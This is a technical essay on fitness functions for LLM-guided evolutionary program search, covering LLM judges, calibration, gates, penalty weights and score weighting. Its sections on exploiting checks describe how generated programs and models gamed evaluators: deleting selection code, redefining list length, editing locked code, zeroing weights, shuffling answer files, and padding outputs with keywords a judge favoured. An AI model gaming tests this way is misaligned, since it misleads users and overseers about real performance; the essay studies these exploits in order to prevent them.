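Zhao and colleagues don't say who or what graded the final DevAI programs, but their figures for GPT-Pilot and the other baselines are identical to those Zhuge and colleagues obtained with an AI agent as the grader. In that earlier study, three human experts also graded the same programs. After discussing their differences, they concluded that GPT-Pilot met 29.0% of the requirements on the strict measure, about 11 percentage points below the AI grader's figure.

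On two other benchmarks, the judge agent that guided the search also graded the outcome. The average score it gave rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, a set of reasoning and planning tasks, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on MatPlotBench, where programs draw charts. A search that selects on a judge's score should raise that score whether or not quality improves. The chart grades are somewhat firmer evidence because they measure similarity to a reference image.

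Zhao and colleagues report no human grading of MADE's final results, so their experiments show that a search can satisfy an LLM judge, but not how much the products improved. The search also produced at most 16 candidates per task, compared with thousands in a long AlphaEvolve run, so it had little chance to find the judge's rarer errors.

### A formula fitted to an expert's choices

The fixed formula that Google Cloud recommends for matters of taste relies on choices between pairs, which people often find easier than giving grades. To build it, the user first picks features that code can measure. An expert then chooses the better candidate in each of many pairs, and a *logistic regression* finds the weights that best explain the choices. If *x*_1 to *x*_n are a candidate's features, its score is

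*s*(*x*) = *w*_1*x*_1 + … + *w*_n*x*_n,

and the model's estimate of the probability that the expert prefers candidate *a* to candidate *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)))).

Suppose the learned score measures readability using two features, whether the functions have docstrings (1 or 0) and how many levels deep the code nests its loops and conditions. In 20 pairs that differ only in the docstrings, the expert chooses the version with docstrings 15 times, so the fitted weight is the natural logarithm of 15/5, or 1.10. In 20 pairs that differ only by one level of nesting, the expert chooses the shallower program 16 times, so the weight for each level is minus the natural logarithm of 16/4, or −1.39.

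A program with docstrings and two levels of nesting scores 1.10 − 2 × 1.39 = −1.67 (calculated with unrounded weights). One with no docstrings and a single level scores −1.39. The formula ranks the second program higher, but gives only a 57% chance that the expert would agree. If the expert had chosen the program with docstrings all 20 times, a larger weight would always fit better, so fitting software usually penalises very large weights.

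During an evolutionary search, this formula adds 1.10 for any docstring, even an uninformative one. The docstrings in the pairs the expert saw presumably explained the code, but the formula recorded only their presence. It also ignores every feature that the user didn't think to measure. As with reward models, the number of choices limits how much selection the formula can support.

### A predictor trained on outcomes

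Sometimes code can measure the real outcome, but doing so takes a lot of time or compute. For example, evaluating a change to a machine-learning program may take hours of training. In that case, the user can train a model on past changes and their measured results, and use it to decide which new changes are worth running.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained such predictors on about 27,000 LLM-proposed changes that they had run. Given a program and a proposed change, the predictor predicts whether the change will improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. On about 1,500 changes kept out of training, the 9-billion-parameter predictor was right 60.7% of the time and the 35-billion-parameter one 63.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general model, was right 46.6% of the time without special training.

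Two parts of the design could make the predictor harder to exploit. Before the predictor reads a proposal, a separate model call rewrites it as a neutral summary without persuasive claims. The predictor must also compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria, though the weight of each criterion is not fixed. Without that list, a 9-billion-parameter predictor learned superficial shortcuts during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3%.

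Bai and colleagues then added the predictors to OpenEvolve. In each round, Gemini proposed 16 changes, the predictor voted 16 times on each, and OpenEvolve ran only the change with the most votes. Across 11 domains, with 30 runs per task, the average score was 38.8 without screening, 39.9 with Gemini as the screener and 41.5 with the smaller trained predictor.

Much of that gain came from the language-model domain, where the score rose from 18.0 to 32.6. But the same small model reached 32.5 there without the special training, so the training can't explain that jump. Without that domain, the smaller predictor's advantage over no screening falls from 2.7 points to about 1.6.

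In this arrangement, the search uses the predictor to choose which programs to run, then uses the measured results to choose which to keep. If the predictor wrongly favours a change, the search wastes a run but doesn't keep the bad program. Each run also produces a new labelled example. Bai and colleagues tested two ways of updating the predictors with these examples during the search, on four tasks. One method improved the final score in all eight combinations of task and predictor, and the other in four of the eight. A user who can't measure the real outcome can't catch the predictor's mistakes this way or collect new examples to update it.

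### A fixed function or a live judge

Google Cloud warns against using a raw LLM rubric as the live score and recommends distilling the rubric into a fixed function first. Its page cites no experiment for this advice, but other work tests parts of it.

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) distilled a judge by asking it to write its rules as code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python functions for each dataset, guided by ten rubrics. Each function reads a question and a response and returns a score. The researchers tested the functions on 500 labelled pairs of responses, kept the most accurate (fewer than 20) and combined their votes. On five preference datasets, the programs chose the preferred response 78.1% of the time, against 85.7% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. The programs made about one and a half times as many errors as GPT-5, but ran roughly 50 times as fast as even mid-sized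 open models.

The functions may need to be specific to the problem. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied programs that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search topic. Programs written separately for each topic came close to the LLM judges, but a single program shared by all topics did worse than a simple word-based classifier. Writing a program for each topic was cheaper than using an LLM judge once there were more than about 200 to 350 documents. An evolutionary search may score thousands of candidates for one problem, so writing a program for each problem could easily be cheaper there too. However, four methods of correcting the programs using labelled errors all failed to improve agreement on new passages.

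Removing noise is a weaker reason to distil a learned score into a program than it seems, because children don't inherit noise. Distillation keeps many of the errors that children do inherit, and it can add new ones because the program's score depends only on the features it measures.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a fixed function that was easier to exploit than a language model's answer. In some runs, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, scored each text by its similarity to a short description of what the user wanted. The highest-scoring texts nearly repeated the description. People gave these texts average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5 across four versions of the search. When a language model judged quality instead, the averages were 1.7 to 4.3, and higher in each of the four comparisons. Each average covers only five texts from one run.

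Live judges are vulnerable to the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search for better prompts in which an LLM judge compared an agent's reasons with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the search found a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a block of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

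A fixed function still has practical advantages. The user can read it, run it on thousands of old candidates before the search, and rescore the whole archive after correcting a mistake. It can also retain most of the accuracy of a judge that calls an LLM. Teng, Cai and An (2026) found in *JET* that a judge evolved on labelled examples predicted rewards about as well after they removed its LLM calls.

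A live judge can read the whole candidate, including things nobody wrote a feature for, and explain what is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues gave the writer only the judge's score, without its comments, MADE's result on the chart benchmark fell from 59.9 to 54.3. But a search can use an LLM's comments without its grades, by taking the fitness from the fixed function and adding the comments to the prompt, as is done with error logs.

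Huang and colleagues combine programs with a live judge, sending it a pair of candidates only when the programs' result is uncertain. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this method was 5 points more accurate than the judge alone and 2.9 times as fast. The time saving would probably shrink late in a search, when candidates are more alike and more comparisons are close.

Google's advice therefore makes most sense when a fixed function agrees with people nearly as well as the live judge does. If distillation loses much of that agreement, the search becomes faster and more consistent but selects for the wrong thing. The user can tell which case applies only by comparing the function and the judge with human choices before the run.

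### Calibrating the score before the run

*Calibration* here means comparing a learned score with human judgements and adjusting it before the search relies on it. The comparison should use different candidates for the same task, because the search has to rank those. A comparison that pools candidates from different tasks can be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across 5,000 prompts with four responses each. But when the judge picked the best of the four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

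Part of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two responses, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. A search could similarly ask the judge whether a child is better than its parent, which is the question Bai and colleagues trained their predictors to answer.

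A high rate of agreement with humans may also be poor evidence that a judge is accurate if most candidates fail. Zhuge and colleagues found that a plain LLM judge matched the human verdict on 84% of the requirements for MetaGPT, one of the systems they tested. MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched on 78%. For OpenHands, which met 43%, the same LLM judge matched on only 60%.

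Average error can mislead in a similar way. In an early version of one of Wahi's systems, a damaged prompt stopped the judge from returning grades, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores improved from 0.96 to 0.92, even though identical scores can't rank candidates. A calibration report should therefore include how often the judge picks the better of two candidates and how often it ties them.

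If the fitness function uses separate grades for individual qualities, each grade needs its own test. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the majority of three experts on the overall winner in 39 of 40 comparisons, but on individual qualities only 75% of the time.

Human judgements also contain errors, so an automated judge that matches one person perfectly may have copied that person's mistakes. The three experts in the study by Zhuge and colleagues disagreed with one another on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. On GPT-Pilot's programs, one expert differed from the eventual consensus 24% of the time, while a majority vote of the three differed 6% of the time. The grading and discussion took 86.5 hours.

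A second LLM is a poor substitute for human labelers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two LLM judges to decide whether agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and the judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases chosen for their difficulty, each judge matched the human label in 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but in 5 of the 23 their shared verdict differed from the human label. These cases can't give the judges' overall accuracy, but they show that the judges can agree and both be wrong.

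The user can measure repeat noise by grading the same candidates several times. Zhao and colleagues did this with charts at a high randomness setting, and found that about 90% of the variance in scores came from differences between charts and 10% from the judge's inconsistency. Averaging ten grades cut the share from inconsistency to about 1%. But those charts varied widely in quality. If the surviving candidates in a search differed only a third as much, the same noise would make up about half of the variance in scores when each candidate is graded once.

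Calibration should also include cases that test for known biases. Wahi's judge of code quality was too lenient towards code that looked tidy. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it allocated, where the reference score was 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the error handling as defensive. Four rounds of changes to the grading instructions did not improve agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that is a difference of only five of the 54 code directories.

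For qualities with a correct answer, a user can also run Gozel's competence probe and use commit-first judging. The user can rely only on human comparisons for matters of taste.

A judge that agrees with human scores on its calibration set may agree less often on other data. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched the human score on 80% of them, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% of all 54. That implies about 41% agreement on the 39 directories outside the tuning set. Part of the drop may come from the labels for those 39, which were produced by a model calibrated to the human scores.

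An evolutionary search moves still further from the calibration set because it keeps producing new candidates. One precaution is to run a short trial search, have people grade its highest-scoring candidates without seeing the scores, and add the graded candidates to the set. If people rank them no higher than the trial's early candidates, the judge needs more work before the full search begins.

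## Using checks and judges as gates

A fitness function can use some of its results as gates instead of adding them all into one number. For example, a route planner that loses parcels would then get no credit for being fast or for writing route notes that an LLM judge likes. Gates also save computing time because the evaluator can run the fastest checks first and stop at the first failure.

### Cheap checks first

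Google Cloud divides an AlphaEvolve evaluator into three stages. Validation checks the program for syntax errors and security violations without running it. Verification runs unit tests and checks constraints in an isolated environment. Evaluation then measures whatever the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. If a program fails validation, the evaluator skips the other two stages and returns a large negative score, such as −10¹². Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests returning −10,000 or −100,000 for such programs, which AlphaEvolve then ignores.

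If a cheap test costs *c*₁, an expensive test costs *c*₂ and a share *p* of candidates passes the cheap one, the average cost per candidate is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used such an evaluator to evolve memory-saving rules for language models. A model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in what is known as a KV cache, and an eviction policy decides which entries to discard. The evaluator checked that a policy was valid code, then tested it on 2% of a benchmark. Only policies that scored at least 45 went on to a larger test. (A model with its full cache scores about 96.)

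In one run of 1,500 iterations, about 12% of candidates survived every stage, and Poudel and colleagues put the saving at roughly eightfold. That figure seems to leave out the evaluation done in the early stages, since 1/0.12 is about 8. If the early stages use 2% of the benchmark, the larger test uses 10%, and 12% of candidates reach it, the average use per candidate is 2% + 0.12 × 10%, or 3.2% of the benchmark. That is about a third of the 10% needed to give every candidate the larger test.

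Staging works only if the quick test passes most of the candidates that would do well on the full evaluation. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-source systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One of them, GEPA, fully evaluates a candidate only if it beats its parent on a small batch of cases. On a network-congestion problem where the same program could get different scores on different runs, GEPA rejected between 89% and 97% of proposals. Cheng and colleagues attribute some of these rejections to noise and recommend taking the median of several evaluations. A more lenient threshold on the quick test would also lose fewer good candidates, but would require more full evaluations.

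### A gate or a graded penalty

Google's documentation supports two ways of treating a program that fails its tests. Google Cloud describes the three stages as gates, and a program reaches the performance stage once it is correct. But *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties "even for hard system constraints", because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none. A score of 0.8 gives the search that information, whereas returning no score makes AlphaEvolve ignore the program.

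Grading failures matters most at the start of a hard search, when every candidate may be invalid and a strict gate would leave nothing to breed from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. One was looking for the smallest number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in any number of dimensions) that would cut every edge in a geometric problem. The number of hyperplanes alone gave the search too little guidance. The AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions but heavily penalizing each missed edge, so that the search could move through them while still preferring complete ones. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all.

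Failed programs can also contain good ideas. Cheng and colleagues added an automatic repair step to OpenEvolve. In one run, it repaired a program that had timed out after 600 seconds, and the new version took 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. This single example is more direct evidence for repairing failed programs than for giving them fitness.

The argument for a strict gate is that performance figures mean little for a program that doesn't do its job. For example, a delivery planner that skips half the parcels will produce short routes quickly. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may produce programs that ignore the constraint because the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It advises increasing the penalty weight "substantially" and, if that fails, telling the LLM in the problem description that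 solutions that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

### How large the penalty must be

The weight needed can be calculated. Let *S* be the total of all the other scores, which lies between *S*_min and *S*_max. Let *V* be the size of the violation, which is zero for a valid candidate and at least *v*_min for an invalid one. With a penalty weight *w*, fitness is

*F* = *S* − *wV*.

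The worst valid candidate has a fitness of *S*_min, and the best invalid one can reach *S*_max − *w* × *v*_min. Every valid candidate therefore outranks every invalid one if

*w* > (*S*_max − *S*_min) / *v*_min.

In other words, a penalty acts as a gate only if the smallest violation costs more than everything else can earn.

Suppose the courier company's planner can earn 0 to 100 points for its routes and another 0 to 10 from an LLM judge for clear notes. It must also pass 50 tests, and *V* is the share it fails, so the smallest nonzero violation is 1/50, or 0.02. The weight on *V* must exceed 110 / 0.02 = 5,500 to ensure that no program that fails a test outscores one that passes them all. With a weight of 1,000, failing one test subtracts only 20 points, so a program that gains 21 points by failing it ends up with a higher total score.

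Later changes to the fitness function can also stop the gate from working. Without the judge, a weight of 5,200 would have been enough, because one failed test subtracted 104 points and the routes could add at most 100. The judge's 10 points raise that maximum to 110, so the weight is too small. Doubling the number of tests halves the smallest violation, so the weight must double too.

For some constraints, no weight is large enough. If *V* measures parcel lateness in minutes, a violation can be a fraction of a second, so *v*_min is effectively zero. The other scores may also have no upper limit, particularly if a candidate exploits a fault in the scoring code. In a circle-packing experiment where legitimate solutions scored about 2.6, some exploits scored more than 10¹⁰, so subtracting 100,000 would have made no practical difference.

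Replacing an invalid candidate's score is safer than subtracting a penalty from it. The evaluator can return *S* for valid candidates and *S*_min − 1 − *V* for invalid ones. Every valid candidate then ranks above every invalid one, and invalid candidates still rank by how close they are to being valid.

With this method, or with a large enough weight, Google's two recommendations agree on which candidate is best. Depending on the selection rule, they can still differ on whether invalid candidates may become parents. Under FunSearch's formula, a candidate with a huge negative score has almost no chance of becoming one. Under CodeEvolve's ranking rule, a larger penalty doesn't change the odds for a candidate that is already last, so the last of three would still be drawn 2 times in 11.

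*Frontis-MA1* (2026) is a system for training and using a model that writes machine-learning programs. Its search method keeps failed programs in the archive but uses them as parents only when it asks the model for a repair. When it asks for an improvement or a combination of two programs, it uses only programs with positive scores. ShinkaEvolve breeds only from correct programs, while OpenEvolve has no correctness gate. Neither was best on all ten problems in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, and the systems differ in too many other ways for the results to show which policy is better.

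### Older rules for invalid candidates

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced this choice long before LLMs wrote programs. Their rules differ mainly in when an invalid candidate may compete on its main score. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) defines the four most common rules.

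- **Penalty.** The method subtracts a multiple of the total violation, as above.
- **Deb's feasibility rules.** A valid candidate beats an invalid one. Between two valid candidates, the better main score wins, and between two invalid ones, the smaller violation wins. The replacement formula above gives the same order.
- **The ε-constraint method.** Candidates whose violation is at most ε compete on the main score as if they were valid. Otherwise the smaller violation wins.
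- **Stochastic ranking.** The method sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If either neighbour is invalid, it compares their main scores with probability *P*_f and their violations the rest of the time.

Outright rejection is stricter than all four because it removes invalid candidates. Three planners from the courier example illustrate how the rules differ. Planner A passes every test and scores 60 on everything else, B fails one test and scores 90, and C fails ten and scores 95.

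| Rule | Order of the candidates |
|---|---|
| Outright rejection | A only |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | B (70), A (60), C (−105) |
| Penalty, weight 5,500 | A (60), B (−20), C (−1,005) |
| Deb's rules | A, B, C |
| ε-constraint, ε = 0.05 | B, A, C |
| Stochastic ranking | Varies with the random draws |

*A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) says Deb's rules are popular partly because they add no parameters to set. Stochastic ranking adds one, *P*_f, but it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) explains that a *P*_f near 0 puts validity first, while a *P*_f near 1 ranks candidates by the main score alone.

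The ε-constraint method can tighten from a lenient gate to a strict one during a run. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) sets ε from the violations among the current leading candidates. With 100 such candidates, ε starts at about the 80th smallest violation and falls to the 20th smallest halfway through the run. It is zero for the last 20% of evaluations, so the ranking follows Deb's rules. According to *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018), an algorithm built on the ε-constraint method won international competitions in constrained optimisation in 2006 and 2010.

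Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared the four rules on 14 test problems, most of which changed during the run, and found that none was best overall. Deb's rules and the ε-constraint method had the lowest average error, stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it succeeded, and the penalty method succeeded most often.

These problems involve lists of numbers, where a smaller violation usually means a solution is closer to valid. The share of failed tests is a less reliable measure of distance, because a program that fails one test may need a single character changed or may rest on an idea that can never pass. A tolerance also gives a learned score more influence. If the main score includes an LLM judge's grade, that grade can rank a program that fails one test above a correct one, so it makes sense to leave the grade out of the comparison until the tolerance reaches zero.

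### Exploiting a verifiable check

All these rules assume that the evaluator can recognise an invalid candidate, but it could not in one of the problems that Cheng and colleagues studied. Some language models divide their work among many sub-networks called experts, and the evolved program had to spread copies of these experts over several processors so that each processor did a similar amount of work. Some candidates achieved a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In a problem about sending data between clouds, candidates cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data.

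Other exploits interfere with the measurement. Bäuerle and colleagues report that some AlphaEvolve candidates returned an unexpected type of object, which made the evaluator compute a high score. One participant found that a program had defined its own type of list and redefined how its length was calculated. An evaluator that relies on that length gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. Copying the output into ordinary lists and numbers before measuring it would prevent this trick.

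The AlphaEvolve interface in that study included a critique agent, an LLM that checked each setup for known weaknesses before the run. It identified common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

A very small edit can also create an exploit. Poudel and colleagues evolved policies that were supposed to sort the cache entries so that the most important came last, then keep only the last part. In two runs, the LLM deleted the code that selected that part, so the policies kept every entry and saved no memory. They scored 95.6, almost the same as a model with its full cache, because the evaluator never counted the entries. After the researchers restored the missing code, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

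Poudel and colleagues then required every stage to check that a policy returned exactly the permitted number of entries, with no duplicates and none outside the valid range. The evaluator now treats any other output as invalid, regardless of its benchmark score.

### Countermeasures

One way to prevent such exploits is to limit what the LLM can change. In another problem that Cheng and colleagues studied, OpenEvolve let the LLM rewrite whole files, and the LLM deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and continued without the limit. Restricting edits to a marked region could have protected the variable. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs larger changes.

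The software has to enforce the restriction on which code the LLM can edit. Poudel and colleagues put markers around the editable code, but the version of OpenEvolve they used neither explained the markers to the LLM nor rejected edits outside them. At iteration 1,073 of a long run, the best program was a genuine policy that scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that had altered the locked code and kept the whole cache ranked first with 95.6.

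An evaluator can undo a change instead of forbidding it. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model, in which candidates can edit any part of the program. At run time, the evaluator inserts its own training data, validation data and formula for measuring error, overriding the candidate's versions.

Google Cloud recommends several further measures. Each catches some exploits and misses others.

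| Countermeasure | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code outside the editable region with the original | Changes to locked code | Exploits inside the region |
| Search the syntax tree for forbidden names such as `os`, `eval` and `getattr` | Many attempts to read files or tamper with the evaluator | A list with a redefined length, which needs none of these names |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Scores that depend on a lucky random choice | Exploits that work every time |
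| Measure how long the program takes | Stored answers that come back in microseconds | Stored answers with a delay |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the LLM can't see | Code written to fit the details of the scorer | Gaps that the search finds by trial and error |

These measures can also reject legitimate programs. A good randomised algorithm may give different answers on different runs unless the evaluator fixes its random seed. In mathematics, a stored answer may be what the user wants, because a construction is valid however the program obtained it.

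When the selection code was editable, the deleted line in Poudel and colleagues' policies would have got past all five. A check on the output caught it. The most useful addition to a set of tests is therefore often a condition that any correct answer must satisfy, even if it seems too obvious to write down.

### A reviewer that can only reject

Users can't write a check for an exploit they haven't thought of, but an LLM judge may recognise one by reading the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that gives such a judge a veto. After a candidate is scored, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper removes flagged candidates from the pool of possible parents.

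The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. Each setting had a budget of 40 million tokens and was run twice. In some settings, the agents that wrote the programs could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The smaller of the two models was the reviewer throughout.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without reviewer |
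|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer improved the search with the stronger model, but the best valid scores don't support this. With the reviewer, they were the same in one setting and slightly lower in the other. The reviewer also used part of the budget, and the search with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the reviewer was on.

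The stronger model certainly produced exploits, since its highest recorded scores without the reviewer exceeded 10¹⁰. To find the best valid score in those runs, Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards discarded every score above 3. That limit is justified because the circles' combined area can't exceed 1, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A one-line check against this bound would have rejected the impossible scores without a reviewer. A reviewer is more useful against an exploit with a believable score, such as 2.65, but the experiment didn't measure how many of those it caught.

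Leaving the exploits in the pool did surprisingly little harm, possibly because Vesper draws 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so programs without exploits were still chosen as parents. Two runs per setting on one problem are too few to tell whether a reviewer would help elsewhere.

*Frontis-MA1* used a judge to read each program before it ran, though in reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. On hard tasks, some models had learned to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it as a solution. If the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, detected an exploit, the program was not run and received a reward of −0.5, below the 0-to-1 range for scored programs. The paper gives no measurement of how well this worked.

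Reviewing code before execution saves computing time and keeps suspicious code from running. But the judge then can't use the result as evidence, and an impossible score is one of the clearest signs of an exploit. A search could do both by reviewing code quickly before it runs, then more closely if the candidate is about to become the new best.

### Why a veto is harder to exploit than a score

A veto has only two outcomes, so a judge's error helps a candidate only if it turns a rejection into a pass. Suppose a judge grades readability out of 10 and the pass mark is 6. A boastful comment that raises the grade from 7 to 9 would add two points to the candidate's fitness if the grade were used as a score, but it has no effect when the grade is used only as a veto. Once candidates pass, selection does not favor adding more such comments.

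When a judge's grade is used as a veto, selection still favours anything that gets a candidate over the pass mark. If the pass mark is 6, a code comment that raises a program's grade from 5 to 6 lets the program compete fully instead of being rejected. If most candidates fall just below the mark, selection can therefore strongly favour those that the judge passes by mistake.

A veto against exploits has a further weakness, which is that a single miss can be enough. The exploit that gets through keeps its inflated score on the main check and may become the most frequent parent. If a reviewer catches each exploit with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that it misses at least one in *n* attempts is

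1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a reviewer catches 90% of exploits, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% over 10 independent attempts and 99.5% over 50. To keep that chance below 5% over 50 attempts, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9% of exploits.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because children copy their parents. If the reviewer consistently catches or consistently misses a certain exploit, more copies don't change whether it gets through, so the risk depends on how many different kinds of exploit the search tries. But if the reviewer's verdict varies from one reading to the next, each new copy is another chance to pass, so the system should store its verdicts and apply them to near-identical programs.

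A second reviewer with the same catch rate and independent errors would reduce the risk over 50 attempts from 99.5% to about 39%, but real reviewers often share errors, as Zhou's panel of three judges did. It is easier to add a verifiable check for each exploit found and not let the judge reinstate candidates that fail it. Keeping the reviewer's reasons out of the prompt also seems sensible, since they could help the LLM write exploits that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

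### Wrongful rejections

A reviewer that catches most exploits can still be wrong about many of the programs it rejects. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 80 are exploits, and the reviewer catches 90% of the exploits but also flags 5% of the legitimate programs. It will flag 72 exploits and 46 legitimate programs, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often their reviewer wrongly rejects programs, so the share of candidates flagged in their table may differ from the share that are exploits.

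Random mistakes of this kind do limited damage, because the search will often produce a similar program that passes. Consistent mistakes are worse, because a reviewer may reject any program that is much shorter, faster or stranger than the rest, and a real discovery may be all three. The search would then lose the candidates it was meant to find, and its score chart would show only slow progress.

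Before the run, the user can measure both error rates by testing the reviewer on known exploits and honest programs, including some unusual honest ones. During the run, the system can set flagged candidates aside instead of deleting them. A person then needs to read only those whose scores would have made them leaders, and can return the honest ones to the pool.

### Removing an exploit's descendants

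If someone later finds an exploit that the reviewer missed, adding a check for it and running that check on the whole archive is more reliable than removing the program and tracing its descendants. The program's children may contain the same code, but so may unrelated programs that the LLM wrote after seeing it in a prompt. The record of parents and children won't lead to those unrelated programs.

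Programs that fail the new check may still be worth repairing. Poudel and colleagues repaired two policies. One scored close to the 69.2 of an established method, while the other was nearly useless. The exploit had given both the same score, so a new evaluation was needed to distinguish them.

Removing an exploit from the archive doesn't restore the legitimate programs it displaced. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, the search had already dropped the legitimate policy from iteration 1,073 by the time the exploit was discovered. A system that saves every candidate, or at least regular copies of the archive, can restart from the last point before the exploit appeared. It should add the new check before restarting, because the same LLM working from the same programs is likely to find the exploit again.

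## Weighting, ranking or separating the scores

Candidates that pass every gate can still differ on several scores. One of the courier company's planners may produce shorter routes, another may run faster, and a third may write notes that the LLM judge prefers. The user can add the scores into one number, use one score only to break ties on another, or keep the scores separate so that the search preserves candidates that are good at different things.

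### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

*F* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*_n*S*_n.

*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolved programs for searching document collections, scored them by 0.8 × recall + 0.2 × nDCG. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, and nDCG is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten. Both run from 0 to 1, so *RankEvolve* could add them without rescaling.

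Most scores need converting. In *Scoring approaches*, Google Cloud warns that if one score runs from 0 to 1 and another has no upper limit, the unlimited one will dominate the sum. It suggests dividing each metric by the initial program's value, so that every metric starts at 1.0. For accuracy *A*, latency *L* and memory use *M*, with a subscript 0 for the initial program, the fitness is

*F* = *w*₁(*A*/*A*₀) − *w*₂(*L*/*L*₀) − *w*₃(*M*/*M*₀).

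Google also tells users to negate anything they want to minimise, but a user who does that before dividing will reward slow programs. If negated latency goes from −120 to −60 milliseconds, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although the program is twice as fast.

Metrics divided by their initial values all start at 1, but they can improve by very different amounts. If the initial program is right 80% of the time, its accuracy ratio can rise by at most 0.25. A program that becomes ten times as fast improves its ratio by 0.9 if the user measures latency, but by 9 if the user measures requests per second. Ratios can also become large when the initial value is near zero. If an LLM judge gives the initial program 0.05 out of 1, later programs can reach a ratio of 20.

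Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, avoid this by measuring how much of the possible improvement a program has achieved. They evolved programs that retrieve documents and use a language model to reorder them, with the aim of better rankings from fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). If *τ* is the number of tokens per query, their two terms are

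*a* = (nDCG − nDCG₀) / (1 − nDCG₀) and *b* = 1 − *τ*/*τ*₀.

If nDCG rises from 0.25 to 0.40, *a* is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. If token use falls from 50,000 to 30,000, *b* is 0.40. Both terms are 0 for the initial program and can't exceed 1. A program that uses far more tokens than the initial one could push *b* far below zero, so Lin and colleagues set a minimum of −1 for both terms.

### How much a score really counts

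A weight sets the value of one point of a score, but the score can affect the ranking only if candidates differ on it. Its effective influence is its weight multiplied by its spread among the current candidates. If a pass rate *C* and a judge's score *J* vary independently, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_J, the variance of the fitness is

*w*_C²σ_C² + *w*_J²σ_J².

Suppose the pass rate has a weight of 0.8 and the judge's score has a weight of 0.2. The standard deviation of the judge's scores stays at 0.10 throughout the run, but the pass rates move closer together as programs improve.

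| Stage of the run | Spread of pass rates | Influence of tests | Influence of judge | Judge's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 1% |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 20% |
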